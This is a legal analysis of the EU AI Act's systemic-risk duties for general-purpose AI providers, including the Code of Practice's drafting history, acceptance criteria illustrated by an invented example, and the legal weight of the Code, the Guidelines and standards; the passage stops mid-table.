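The Code's drafting history is some of the best evidence that the definition of systemic risk does not settle how to treat fundamental-rights risks. The drafters all worked from the same definition, in Article 3(65), but they changed how the Code treated discrimination twice in eight months.

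| Version | Risks on the main list | Position of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Six | On the main list |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Four | On a list of optional risks |
| Final Code, July 2025 | Four | An example that signatories must consider when they look for other risks |

DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft* lists the six original risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. Signatories had to base their assessments on this list, according to A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI Code of Practice*. The final Code no longer lists automated AI research separately but mentions it under loss of control.

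Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* reported that assessing the risk of discrimination had become optional by the third draft of the Code of Practice. The drafters appeared to reason that human-rights risks were not among the main risks that stem from high-impact capabilities. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the digital-rights group Center for Democracy & Technology criticised this as a narrow reading of the Act. This reading would require a direct causal link between a risk and the abilities that put a model ahead of its rivals, and so would exclude many risks to fundamental rights.

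Some of the Act's negotiators objected too. Seven members of the European Parliament who had led work on the Act for their committees or political groups wrote to Virkkunen in March 2025, as Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reported. In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), they complained that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become voluntary, and insisted that "this was never the intention of the trilogue agreement". (A trilogue is a negotiation between the Parliament, the Council and the Commission.) The letter shows what these negotiators thought they had agreed, but it carries limited legal weight because they wrote it about nine months after the Act's adoption and the courts interpret the text that the legislature passed.

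The final Code is a compromise. Signatories can no longer treat fundamental rights as optional, because they must consider them when they look for further risks. But they may still conclude that a particular risk to those rights is not systemic, which they cannot do with the four specified risks. Hacker and colleagues call this a "fundamental rights gap" and doubt that providers will give discrimination or false outputs as much attention as those four.

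Some of the changes may reflect bargaining rather than shifts in how the drafters understood Article 3(65). Hacker and colleagues describe considerable tension during the drafting over whether to concentrate on extreme dangers or to give equal weight to present-day harms, whose costs are harder for providers to estimate. However, weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, loss of control and manipulation were on the main list in all three versions.

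The experts who led the work on the safety chapter want the Commission to resolve the remaining doubt by confirming that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier. Hacker and colleagues instead want the EU to remove that restriction from the definition, along with the reference to the Union market. Either change would make it easier for a provider to know what to do about discrimination, but the 2026 amendment left the wording as it was.

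## How far the risks must be reduced

Providers must mitigate the systemic risks they identify in their models, but Article 55 does not state how much risk may remain. Under the Code, each signatory sets its own limit, justifies it and keeps to it. This gives signatories a way to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but they can't be sure that the AI Office will agree with their limit.

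### A duty without an end point

Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". Mitigating a risk means making the harm less likely or less severe. Read literally, the provision would allow a provider to comply by cutting the yearly chance of a major attack from 1% to 0.9%. A court would be unlikely to accept that, but nothing in the provision shows whether 0.5% or 0.01% would be low enough.

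The article, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, does not set even a general standard for the duty to mitigate, although it requires evaluation tools to reflect the "state of the art" and cybersecurity to be "adequate".

A provider could use the definition of systemic risk to decide when it has reduced a risk enough. If a risk no longer has a significant impact on the Union market, it is no longer systemic, so perhaps the provider has done enough. This would be a sensible minimum, but it depends on the undefined word "significant".

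The principle of proportionality gives a little more guidance. The Code's signatories recognise that mitigation should be proportionate to the risk, a principle the Act sets for codes of practice. A provider should therefore do more about a possible pandemic than about a brief power cut, and need not spend unlimited sums to remove a trivial danger. But the principle does not set a figure for how much pandemic risk may remain.

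### What Article 9 and the DSA require

The EU legislature has written duties elsewhere that are more informative about how far risks must be reduced. Article 9 of the AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as a program that screens job applicants, and Article 35 of the DSA covers very large online platforms and search engines. The table compares Article 55(1)(b) with the text of these two articles, taken from the European Commission's *Article 9* and the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Art. 35 DSA*.

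| | AI Act, Article 55(1)(b) | AI Act, Article 9 | DSA, Article 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must achieve | "Assess and mitigate" systemic risks | Remaining risk "judged to be acceptable" | "Reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures |
| Must it set thresholds before testing? | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |
| Types of measure named | None | Design changes, controls, information and training | Eleven, from changing algorithms to labelling deepfakes |

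Article 9 requires the risk from each hazard and the system's overall risk to be acceptable. It also requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. Suppose a medical program misses 2% of emergencies and its provider considers that acceptable. If a feasible design change would halve that rate, Article 9 still appears to require the change.

However, Article 9 does not specify who judges whether a risk is acceptable, or by what measure. It is clearer than Article 55 mainly because the provider knows it must make this judgement and must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it has defined in advance. This is easier for a system with one intended purpose, whose mistakes the provider can count, than for a general-purpose model. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, an article on proportionality in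 the Act, argues that further guidance is needed even for high-risk systems.

Lawyers could draw opposite conclusions from the difference in wording. They could argue that the legislature knew how to write a test of acceptability and deliberately left it out of Article 55. They could also argue that the legislature left the details to the Code, in which case a court might interpret "mitigate" as "reduce to an acceptable level". The second reading is more plausible, because it would be odd to hold the most capable models to a lower standard than a recruitment program. No EU court has had to decide this.

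The DSA requires mitigation measures to be reasonable, proportionate and effective, but it does not set a limit on the risk that remains after them. A platform can take reasonable and proportionate steps against disinformation and still have a lot of it. The article also does not specify how effective the measures must be.

Platforms get more help with this wording than AI providers do. Besides the eleven types of measure, the DSA provides for yearly reports on best practices and allows the Commission to issue guidelines on specific risks. The first yearly report covers risks such as dangerous products and threats to children and presents measures against them, according to *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks* by UKE, Poland's communications regulator. Article 55 does not provide for such reports.

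### Whether every identified risk needs mitigation

Palumbo sees no indication in either the AI Act or the DSA that a company must mitigate every systemic risk it identifies. He treats assessment and mitigation as connected stages that need not cover the same risks. In his view, the company chooses which risks to mitigate and how, and the Commission supervises that choice. The work he cites in support, by the legal scholar Martin Husovec, concerns the DSA.

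His reading fits the DSA better than the AI Act. The DSA puts assessment in Article 34 and mitigation in Article 35, whereas Article 55 of the AI Act covers both in one phrase, "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". The natural meaning is that a provider must mitigate the same risks it assesses.

Not everyone agrees with Palumbo, even about the DSA. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, describes Article 35 in *Reasonable, proportionate and effective?* as requiring companies to address the risks they have identified. Article 35's wording gives this reading some support, because the measures must be "tailored to the specific systemic risks identified".

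The Code also counts against Palumbo's reading. Its signatories must determine whether each identified systemic risk and the overall risk are acceptable, and must take further measures if any of them is not.

In practice the disagreement is narrower than it sounds. Suppose a provider identifies five risks and finds that four are already very low. Under the Code it needs no new measures for those four, much as Palumbo would expect. The readings conflict if the fifth risk is high and the provider doesn't want to mitigate it because doing so would make the model less useful. Palumbo's reading would let the provider leave the risk unmitigated unless the Commission objected. That seems hard to reconcile with Article 55, since there would be little point in making a provider assess a serious risk that it was free to ignore.

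### How a signatory of the Code reaches a decision

The Code turns the bare duty to mitigate into a procedure. In the European Commission's text, it has six main steps:

1. The provider writes a Safety and Security Framework, a document that explains how it will assess and mitigate systemic risks. It must finish this within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy.
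2. The provider defines risk tiers, which are levels of danger that it describes in terms of what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The provider explains which safeguards each tier would require and how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. For risks outside the Code's four specified ones, it may use other acceptance criteria if tiers are unsuitable.
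3. It evaluates the model with methods that are at least state of the art, such as adversarial testing or studies of how much the model helps people with a dangerous task. It then estimates the probability and severity of the harm.
4. It adds a safety margin for what the tests may have missed. The model might improve after the assessment, the testers might not have drawn out everything it can do, or users might get around its safeguards.
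5. It decides whether to proceed. If a risk is not acceptable, or is likely to stop being acceptable soon, the provider has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Where necessary it must also restrict, withhold or withdraw the model.
6. It sends the AI Office a Model Report by the time of release, with a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable and the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The report can follow up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith and has an interim report.

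The deadline in the first step matters because a provider could otherwise test its model first and then choose a limit that the model already met. Notification can fall due before training ends, so a provider will often have to set its criteria before it has the final results. It can change the criteria later, but it has to record how and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days.

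CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the safety chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices", but the chapter does not set the acceptable level of risk. Its glossary defines acceptance criteria as the criteria that signatories use to decide whether risks are acceptable, but does not define "acceptable".

The Code indirectly limits a provider's choice of criteria by requiring its framework to be state of the art. The glossary defines "state of the art" as going beyond "best practice", meaning the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best available. A provider will therefore find its criteria harder to defend if they are much looser than its competitors', and the standard can tighten as competitors improve.

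A provider may also compare a new model with an earlier "safe reference model". An earlier model qualifies only if, among other things, the provider has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. If the new model scores no higher on the relevant benchmarks and shows no other sign of greater danger, the provider can skip some of the Code's requirements, such as giving outside evaluators access after release. This is useful for a small, cheap version of an older model, but not for the first model to reach a new level of capability.

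### One test result and two decisions

In an invented example, two signatories, Alder and Birch, each test how much their new model could help someone misuse biology. Each recruits 200 volunteers with no scientific training and gives them a harmless laboratory task that resembles a step in making a biological weapon. Half can use the model with its safeguards on, and the other half can use only the internet.

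At both companies, 10 of the 100 volunteers without the model succeed, and 25 of the 100 with it. The model therefore raises the success rate by 15 percentage points. Alder and Birch had set different limits:

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Measured increase | 15 points | 15 points |
| Highest increase it considers acceptable | 30 points | 20 points |
| Safety margin | 10 points | 10 points |
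| Releases if the measured increase is below | 20 points | 10 points |
| Decision | Releases | Does not release |

Both companies may well have complied with the Code. Each set a measurable limit in advance, added a margin and followed its own rule. The Code does not require them to choose the same limit, so Birch's decision does not by itself put Alder in breach.

The AI Office could still make three arguments against Alder. First, it could ask why an increase of 30 points is acceptable. A good answer would connect the number to harm, for example by estimating how many people might attempt an attack and which later steps would still stop most of them. If Alder chose 30 because it expected its model to score lower, it has not justified the limit.

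The office could also object to Alder's margin. With 100 people in each group, the statistical uncertainty is about 10 points either way, so the true increase could plausibly be from 5 to 25 points. The margin covers that uncertainty but leaves no room for users who get around the safeguards or for later improvements to the model. This is probably the office's best argument, because the Code specifically requires the margin to account for such things. The same objection applies to Birch's margin, but Birch did not release its model.

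Finally, the office could use Birch's lower limit as evidence that Alder's framework is not state of the art. One stricter competitor would be weak evidence, since Birch might be more cautious or have less to gain from a quick release. The argument would be much stronger if nearly every provider set its limit at 20 points or less.

Birch would be hard to criticise for holding its model back. But the Code's test of acceptability applies to developing and using a model as well as releasing it. If Birch's own engineers kept using the model, the office could ask why that was acceptable. It could also object if Birch raised its limit to 30 points soon after seeing the result and could give no scientific reason for the change.

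### What the Commission can demand

If the AI Office remained worried about Alder's model, it could evaluate the model itself. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can request mitigation measures if that evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level".

The article's more general power to request measures that bring a provider into compliance mentions Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55. So the Commission needs evidence about the model's danger to request mitigation, and can't rely only on a preference for Birch's number.

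Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. Alder might offer to give detailed biological answers only to laboratories it has vetted. The Commission could make that commitment binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Alder would then know what was enough for this model, but only after deciding to release it.

The Commission can fine a provider for breaching Article 55 without first requesting measures under Article 93, so Alder may not get a warning before it is fined.

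### Whether this is discretion or uncertainty

A provider has discretion if it may choose among several lawful limits. It faces uncertainty if the Commission will accept only some of those limits and the provider learns which ones after it has chosen. Article 55 is compatible with both. Whether Alder has discretion or faces uncertainty depends on whether the AI Office would accept a well-reasoned limit that the Office would not have chosen itself.

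In *Poland*, the online copyright case, the Court of Justice accepted that discretion can help a company. But the platforms in that case chose their measures within firm limits. A provider under Article 55 also chooses, in effect, how much danger the public has to accept, and the reasoning in *Poland* gives less support to that choice.

Palumbo describes this power as "quasi-regulatory" because decisions of this kind normally belong to the EU's legislature and executive. He also points out that companies have a commercial interest in how they manage risk. He worries that providers have too much freedom, while the companies complain about a lack of guidance. Both can be right, since a provider may be free to choose a limit without knowing whether the Commission will approve of it.

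Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, makes a related criticism of enforcement, arguing that providers decide what "safe" means and when to stop testing but do not have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without prescribing them. Her description is too pessimistic about signatories of the Code, who have to justify their acceptance criteria to the AI Office and keep track of key decisions. But the office may still find it hard to compare providers' tiers, and providers that have not signed have made no such commitments.

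The EU could have had a third party set the limits. Before the Code existed, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts about "red lines" set by a third party that would immediately halt a model's development or release. Between 51% and 78% of the experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that this would effectively reduce systemic risk, and 97% thought it technically feasible.

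Support for risk assessments before release was higher, at 70% to 86%. The survey suggests that leaving the limit to providers was a choice rather than a technical necessity. It does not show that limits set by outside bodies would work well in practice, because only about 8% of the experts worked in industry and the questions assumed competent regulators.

The Commission may judge a provider's choice with hindsight. Suppose Alder estimated a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 that its model would contribute to an attack, and an attack happened within months. That would not prove the estimate wrong, because unlikely events sometimes happen. Officials would still find it hard to ignore the attack when they reviewed Alder's reasoning.

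The Code gives Alder some protection, since Alder's framework and Model Report record what it knew and why it went ahead. A careful record would also make negligence harder to prove if the Commission wanted to fine Alder. But these records help mainly if the dispute is about the estimate. If the Commission thinks a chance of 1 in 1,000 was always too high, the records would prove that Alder knowingly accepted it.

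The AI Office could reduce this danger by publishing examples of limits it considers too high, or by promising to judge each limit on what the provider could have known at the time. The Commission has begun to publish detailed work on interpreting the Code, but its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers who in a company should manage systemic risks, not how much risk the company may accept.

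## What legal weight the code, the guidelines and technical standards carry

Following the Code puts a provider in a stronger position, but the Commission can still fine it. Only a harmonised standard would create a legal presumption that a provider complies with Article 55, and no such standard exists for general-purpose AI models. The Commission's Guidelines also offer protection, because the Commission cannot easily punish a provider for doing what they recommend.

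| Text | Who writes it | Whom it binds | What a provider gains by following it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Code | Independent experts, with input from providers and others | Nobody, although signatories make commitments | Evidence that it complies |
| The Guidelines | The Commission | To some extent, the Commission itself | The Commission needs a good reason to depart from them |
| A harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Nobody | A presumption of conformity |
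| The 2026 regulation on enforcement procedure | The Commission | The Commission and providers | Procedural rights, but no answer on what Article 55 requires |

### The Code as evidence of compliance

Under the original version of Article 56, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 56 Codes of practice*, a code of practice should cover the type and nature of systemic risks as well as the measures for assessing and managing them. The legislature therefore expected the Code to help explain Article 3(65).

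The Commission published its assessment of the Code on 1 August 2025, one day before the duties in Chapter V began to apply. It concluded that the Code was adequate and contributed to the proper application of the Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined general purpose artificial intelligence code*. The AI Board made a separate assessment.

In these assessments, the Commission decided that the Code's measures cover the duties in the Act. It did not decide whether any particular signatory has carried out those measures well, so a signatory that chooses a poor test or accepts too much risk cannot defend itself by pointing to the assessments.

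Article 55(2), as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 55.2*, allows a provider of a model with systemic risk to rely on a code "to demonstrate compliance" until a harmonised standard is published. Complying with a standard gives the provider a presumption of conformity, but only for the obligations the standard covers. If a standard explained how to test a model but not how much risk may remain, the presumption would apply only to the testing.

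The difference lies in who bears the burden of proof. If a provider followed a harmonised standard, the Commission would have to show that the provider had broken the law anyway. A provider that followed the Code can offer this as evidence, and the Commission decides how much weight to give it. According to the Code's objectives, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

Alder, the invented signatory, chose to accept an increase of up to 30 percentage points in volunteers' success at a biological task, and under the Code it has to defend that figure. If a harmonised standard allowed 30 points, Alder could rely on that figure and the Commission would have to explain why it was not good enough.

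The difference matters less once the Commission wants to impose a fine, since it then has to prove the infringement in any case. Signing can also affect the size of the fine, because Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount. This probably helps a signatory that kept its commitments, but it might not help one that broke them.

The Code creates no legally binding obligations, as Paul, Weiss note, so breaking a commitment is not an offence in itself. The Commission would still have to show a breach of the Act. But a signatory that ignored its commitments would lose its best evidence that it had complied with the Act.

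### Why the Code cannot become compulsory

The original Act allowed the Commission to give a code "general validity" throughout the EU by an implementing act, but did not explain what that meant. General validity might have made the Code the only accepted way to comply, even for companies that had refused to sign it. It might also have changed very little, since nothing in the Act gave such a code a presumption of conformity.

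The Commission does not appear to have used this power, and the 2026 amendment removed it. The European Parliament and Council reasoned that codes have "limited legal effect" and so do not need formal approval. The Commission now assesses a code's adequacy itself, taking "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion.

The amendment also settled a doubt about the Code's status. Article 55(2) refers to an "approved" code, and before 2026 one could argue that only an implementing act could approve one. On that reading, the 2025 Code would have had no effect under Article 55(2), despite the favourable assessments. Recital 41 of the amendment makes clear that providers should be able to rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

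The drafting still contains two slips. Article 55(2) keeps the word "approved", although the approval procedure no longer exists. The recital cites Article 54(2), which is about authorised representatives, for the providers' right to rely on a code, but the correct reference is evidently Article 55(2). A court would probably recognise both as errors, but they are unfortunate in an amendment meant to make the Act easier to apply.

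The Commission still has one way to impose detailed, binding rules. If the AI Office finds a code inadequate, Article 56(9) allows the Commission to adopt common rules for carrying out the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Those rules would apply to every provider, including those that had refused to sign the code.

### Providers that do not sign

A provider that does not adhere to the Code must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Act does not define "adequate" here, and it sets no deadline for the Commission's assessment.

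The Guidelines indicate that the Commission expects a provider that has not signed the Code to report its measures to the AI Office, for instance by comparing them with the Code's measures and explaining the gaps. The provider may therefore still have to use the Code as a benchmark. It may also receive more requests for information, because the AI Office will know less about how the provider works.

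Lawyers at the Irish firm William Fry made a similar point in July 2025, according to Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*. Their main example was the copyright chapter, which they thought had become a quasi-regulatory framework.

If a provider declines to sign the Code but adopts every measure in its Safety and Security chapter, the Commission would need a good reason to reject measures it accepts from signatories. The Commission has already found those measures adequate, and the EU principle of equal treatment requires it to treat comparable cases alike.

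A provider that uses its own methods takes a bigger risk. For example, it might use automated tests, which it believes are more accurate, instead of trials with human volunteers. Even if it is right, it will not know whether the Commission agrees until the Commission has looked at the tests. Most of the uncertainty in Article 55 comes with this freedom to choose another route.

### How guidelines bind the Commission

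Commission guidelines are not law, and a court can interpret the Act differently. In *Rosneft*, for example, the Court of Justice rejected a reading of "financial assistance" that the Commission had supported with its own published guidance.

Courts may still have to consider such texts. In *Grimaldi* (1989), a man who had worked in Belgium sought compensation for a hand disease that was not on the Belgian list of occupational diseases, and two Commission recommendations supported his claim. The Court of Justice held that recommendations cannot create rights enforceable in court, but that national courts must take them into consideration, especially when they help to interpret national measures or supplement binding EU rules. The same reasoning probably applies to the Guidelines if, for example, someone sues a provider for damages in a national court.

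The effect on the Commission is stronger. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), the Commission had calculated fines for a cartel of district heating pipe makers under guidelines it published after the cartel ended. The Court of Justice held that the Commission limits its own discretion by publishing such rules. If it departs from them without good reason, it may breach the principle of equal treatment or the protection of legitimate expectations, which protects people who reasonably relied on an authority's assurances.

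The Guidelines give a provider useful protection on the questions they answer. Suppose a company fine-tunes another company's model with a tenth of the original training compute, well below the one-third threshold. The Commission could hardly fine the company for failing to notify it without pointing to something unusual about the case.

The pipe companies, however, lost their argument that they could not have foreseen the higher fines under the new guidelines. The Court held that the Commission may raise the level of fines within the limits set by law, and that companies must take this into account. A provider therefore can't insist that the Commission keep its current Guidelines. If the Commission tightened them and applied the change to past conduct, the provider would have a better argument than the pipe companies did, because those companies already knew that cartels were illegal and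 were surprised only by the size of the fines.

Informal contacts with the AI Office offer less protection. The EU courts recognise a legitimate expectation only if the authority gave precise, unconditional and consistent assurances that comply with the law. A clear written statement that a certain safety margin is sufficient might qualify, but an official's remark in a meeting that the office has "no further questions for now" would not.

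The Guidelines also omit the subject on which providers most need assurance. Palumbo observes that they cover the scope of the duties and procedure, but do not explain what systemic risks are or how providers should assess and mitigate them. The Code explains more of this, but Palumbo points out that it is not official Commission guidance.

The AI Office was aware of this gap while the Code was being drafted. In a note in the second draft, from December 2024, it suggested that the discussion of what "systemic risk" means might belong in its guidelines. The drafters kept a list of risks in the Code, and the Guidelines, published in July 2025, do not address the question.

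### Harmonised standards that do not yet exist

European standards bodies such as CEN and CENELEC write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. The Act allows for standards on the duties of providers of general-purpose AI models, but the Commission has apparently not requested one that covers Article 55. The standards now in preparation are for high-risk AI systems, and they are late.

The European Parliament and Council postponed the rules on high-risk systems, citing the delay in standards as one reason. Providers of models with systemic risk had no standard either, but their duties and the Commission's enforcement powers still began on schedule. The Code partly justifies this difference because it gives these providers practical guidance, but it does not give them the legal protection that a standard would.

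The 2026 amendment requires the Commission to request further standards without undue delay, so that companies can comply with the AI Act and other product laws together. These standards are only for high-risk systems, so they do not fill the gap. The Commission could instead adopt "common specifications", which also give a presumption of conformity and can cover models. But Article 41 normally requires it to request a standard first and find that the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline or produced an unsuitable standard.

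If a standard is eventually written, providers will need access to it, and so, to some extent, will everyone else. But standards bodies usually hold copyright in their standards and sell them. The Court of Justice has dealt with this issue in two cases.

*Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (2022) concerned an EU law that limits the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide emitted by cigarettes. Manufacturers had to measure these emissions by methods set out in international standards, which the EU had not published in its Official Journal. A Dutch foundation argued that the methods gave low readings because the measuring machine leaves open the tiny filter holes that a smoker's fingers and lips partly cover. The Court held that the unpublished standards could not bind the general public but could bind the manufacturers, who had access to them through national standards bodies.

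In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mainly on toy safety. The Commission refused because the standards were protected by copyright. The Court of Justice annulled the refusal. It held that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

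These judgments make it unlikely that a provider could avoid a standard by arguing that it had to pay for a copy. Outsiders benefit more, because a civil-society group that wanted to know how much biological risk a standard allowed could ask the Commission for the text. Providers now write their own acceptance criteria in documents that go to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

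### Companies that help to write their own duties

Carey objects that the companies whose models create systemic risks help to define their own legal obligations when they assess their models and when they take part in drafting the Code and, in future, standards. He questions whether such texts reduce risk or only make self-regulation look like compliance. He borrows from research on online gambling the idea that an industry can use a code to develop its own morality.

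Under Article 56(3) of the Act, the AI Office may invite providers to take part in drawing up a code, while civil-society groups, academics and others "may support the process". In practice, providers had their own workshops with the experts who led the drafting. Most other participants had to rely on written comments and a few large online meetings.

But independent experts, not providers, wrote the Code, and they did not need the companies' agreement to include a measure. Carey was writing about the drafts, and the final text contains requirements, such as external evaluations, that the companies' trade associations opposed. The companies' leverage was that they could refuse to sign. A code without signatures would have been of little use, so the drafters had a reason to avoid measures that the largest providers would reject.

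Carey's objection is mainly about legitimacy. The companies' involvement may even improve legal certainty. A provider that commented on several drafts and attended the workshops knows fairly well what the drafters meant, and it would struggle to convince a court that the result took it by surprise. A company that enters the market in 2027 has only the published text to work from.

Moving from a code to a harmonised standard would probably strengthen Carey's objection. Standards bodies work by consensus, and much of the expertise in their committees comes from industry. Providers would therefore have the most influence over the text that would protect them best.

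### A report on how to read the Code

Parts of the Code, which was meant to make the Act easier to apply, now need explaining themselves. In October 2026 the European Commission published a report devoted to Commitment 8, which deals with who in a company is responsible for systemic risk.

The report concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification. This measure requires a provider to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The other two measures require enough staff, money, information and computing power for these tasks, and a healthy "risk culture".

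The report applies the method lawyers use to interpret legislation. It examines the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and the purpose of the measure, and considers general principles of EU law such as proportionality. It then draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with priorities for providers and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

The report probably reduces uncertainty about Commitment 8, because a compliance officer will find a checklist more useful than a principle. It is less clear whether a provider can hold the Commission to that checklist. The report is framed as an answer to a research question, and the Commission has not adopted it as guidelines, so *Dansk Rørindustri*, which limits the Commission's freedom to depart from its own guidelines, might not apply. A provider that met every item on the checklist could still use this as evidence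 of care, which would make negligence harder to prove.

Its subject, how to divide up responsibility for risk, is also one of the easier ones. Companies in banking and aviation have long experience of doing this, and a provider that gets it slightly wrong can reorganise. No comparable body of practice exists for acceptance criteria, such as how much a model may help an amateur with a biological weapon. A report that covered those criteria in the same detail would be much more useful to providers, but also much harder to write.

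### Binding rules on enforcement

The most recent binding text, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), sets procedural rules for the Commission's evaluations of models and for proceedings that may end in a fine. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), eight days after the enforcement powers began.

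Three of its recitals give legal certainty as a reason for the rules, and in procedural matters they do provide it:

- When the Commission demands access to a model, it must specify the technical means, the components, the conditions and the time limit. The access can be as extensive as that of the provider's own employees.
- Before it imposes a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply.
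- The provider then receives the documents that the findings mention, with confidential parts removed.
- There are time limits for imposing fines and for collecting them.

None of this clarifies what Article 55 requires of a provider. The question is more urgent because the Commission may order interim measures even before it opens proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health. It can keep a model off the market on the basis of a "prima facie" finding, meaning that the provider appears at first sight to have broken the law. A provider could therefore lose months of sales over a provisional view of a duty that no court has yet interpreted.

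The rules on access to the file also mean that Alder might pay a fine and still not know exactly what its competitors had done better. Suppose the Commission argues that Alder's limit is much looser than its competitors'. The documents proving this would contain the competitors' business secrets. Alder's outside lawyers and technical experts could normally see the full versions but would not be allowed to tell Alder what was in them.

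A provider can't treat a decision to close proceedings as permanent approval, because the Commission can reopen the case if, among other things, the decision was based on incomplete information or the model's systemic risks change significantly. This is reasonable for a technology that changes after release.

The Commission has since drafted similar rules for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission would have five years to impose a fine, that any of six investigative steps would restart the period, and that the total could not exceed ten years. In its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), the Future of Life Institute broadly supports the draft's time limits because they add to legal certainty, but asks for better protection for third parties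 that give the Commission information.

Providers also learn about the AI Office's views from the questions it asks. Mätzler thinks the information requests of August 2026 show what the Office expects of providers. These requests help the companies that received them, but they are a poor substitute for published guidance because other providers have to rely on second-hand accounts.

### Whether the uncertainty has gone or moved

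How much these texts reduce uncertainty depends on the question. A company that wants to know whether fine-tuning makes it a provider can find a numerical threshold in the Guidelines and expect the Commission to follow it. The Guidelines have removed much of the uncertainty on this question, even though they are not binding.

The Act left the question of how much risk is acceptable to the Code, and the Code left it to each provider's own framework, which the AI Office will judge. Each step adds useful information about how to reach and record a decision, but the provider still has to predict what the AI Office will accept, as it would under Article 55 alone.

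Defenders of this arrangement point out that a code is easier to correct than a regulation. The experts who led the Safety and Security chapter finished it about nine months after their appointment, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's site. The Act, by contrast, took more than three years from the Commission's proposal to its entry into force. The Code also provides for a review at least every two years, and under Article 56 the AI Office is to encourage changes as standards emerge.

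The EU can sometimes legislate quickly. It adopted the 2026 amendment less than eight months after the Commission proposed it, less time than the experts took to produce the Code. But that case was unusually urgent because a deadline for high-risk systems was approaching, and Parliament and the Council could not work at that speed every time a new kind of risk appeared. The Commission can revise its Guidelines without either of them.

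The Code can be revised faster than the Act, which is most useful when the text is wrong or incomplete. If the AI Office concluded that providers were setting their limits for biological risk too high, it could add a maximum to the Code long before the Act could be amended. But quick revision also makes planning harder, because a provider that begins a year-long training run under one version of the Code may have to release the model under another. The Act does not specify whether a company that signed the first version is committed to the second.

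## Whether a fast-moving technology needs open-ended law

The main reply to the critics is that the legislature had no better option. The argument has three steps:

1. Legislators cannot list in advance the harms of models that nobody has built yet.
2. If they tried, the list would soon go out of date, or companies would find ways around it.
3. An open-ended provision, which authorities and courts make more concrete over time, therefore protects people better.

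Article 3(65) leaves open both how a model might cause harm and how much harm makes a risk systemic. The speed at which AI changes is a good argument for leaving the cause open, but a weaker one for leaving the amount open, because 50 deaths will be as serious in 2030 as they are today.

### What legislators can foresee

*The Transformation of European Risk Regulation* (Vargas and De Gregorio, 2026) contrasts EU digital law with food safety and environmental law, where regulators can test for many hazards. The effects of digital technologies are diffuse, depend on context and are hard to predict. The EU therefore asks companies to assess risks more against values such as fundamental rights and democracy than against scientific measurements.

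Even so, the EU can sometimes set a limit without knowing where the harm will come from. Its 2008 air quality directive, which Vargas and De Gregorio discuss, sets binding limits for nitrogen dioxide. The legislature did not have to predict which cars or factories would emit the gas.

Article 55 is closer to another of their examples, the EU's rules on environmental impact assessments, which list broad factors such as soil, water and human health but do not prescribe a result. But after an environmental assessment, a public authority decides whether to approve the project, whereas under Article 55 the provider both assesses the risk and decides whether to go ahead.

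The main dangers of AI models were also not hard to predict. The Code's four specified risks were on its main list from the first draft to the last. The legislature could have named them in Article 3(65) and kept an open category for anything new.

### When it pays to decide in advance

Lawyers often discuss this problem as a choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, because its content is fixed before anyone drives. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, because someone has to work out what is reasonable in each case. An open-ended provision is a standard in this sense.

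Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more for people to interpret and for authorities to apply. A rule is therefore more likely to be worth its cost if many people will use it.

These invented figures show why the number of providers matters. Suppose a detailed rule on acceptable risk costs €30 million to research and write, and each model assessment under it costs €0.2 million in legal work. An open-ended provision costs €3 million to write, but each assessment costs €1.2 million. Every provider assesses one model a year.

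| Companies and period | Assessments | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the open-ended provision |
|---|---|---|---|
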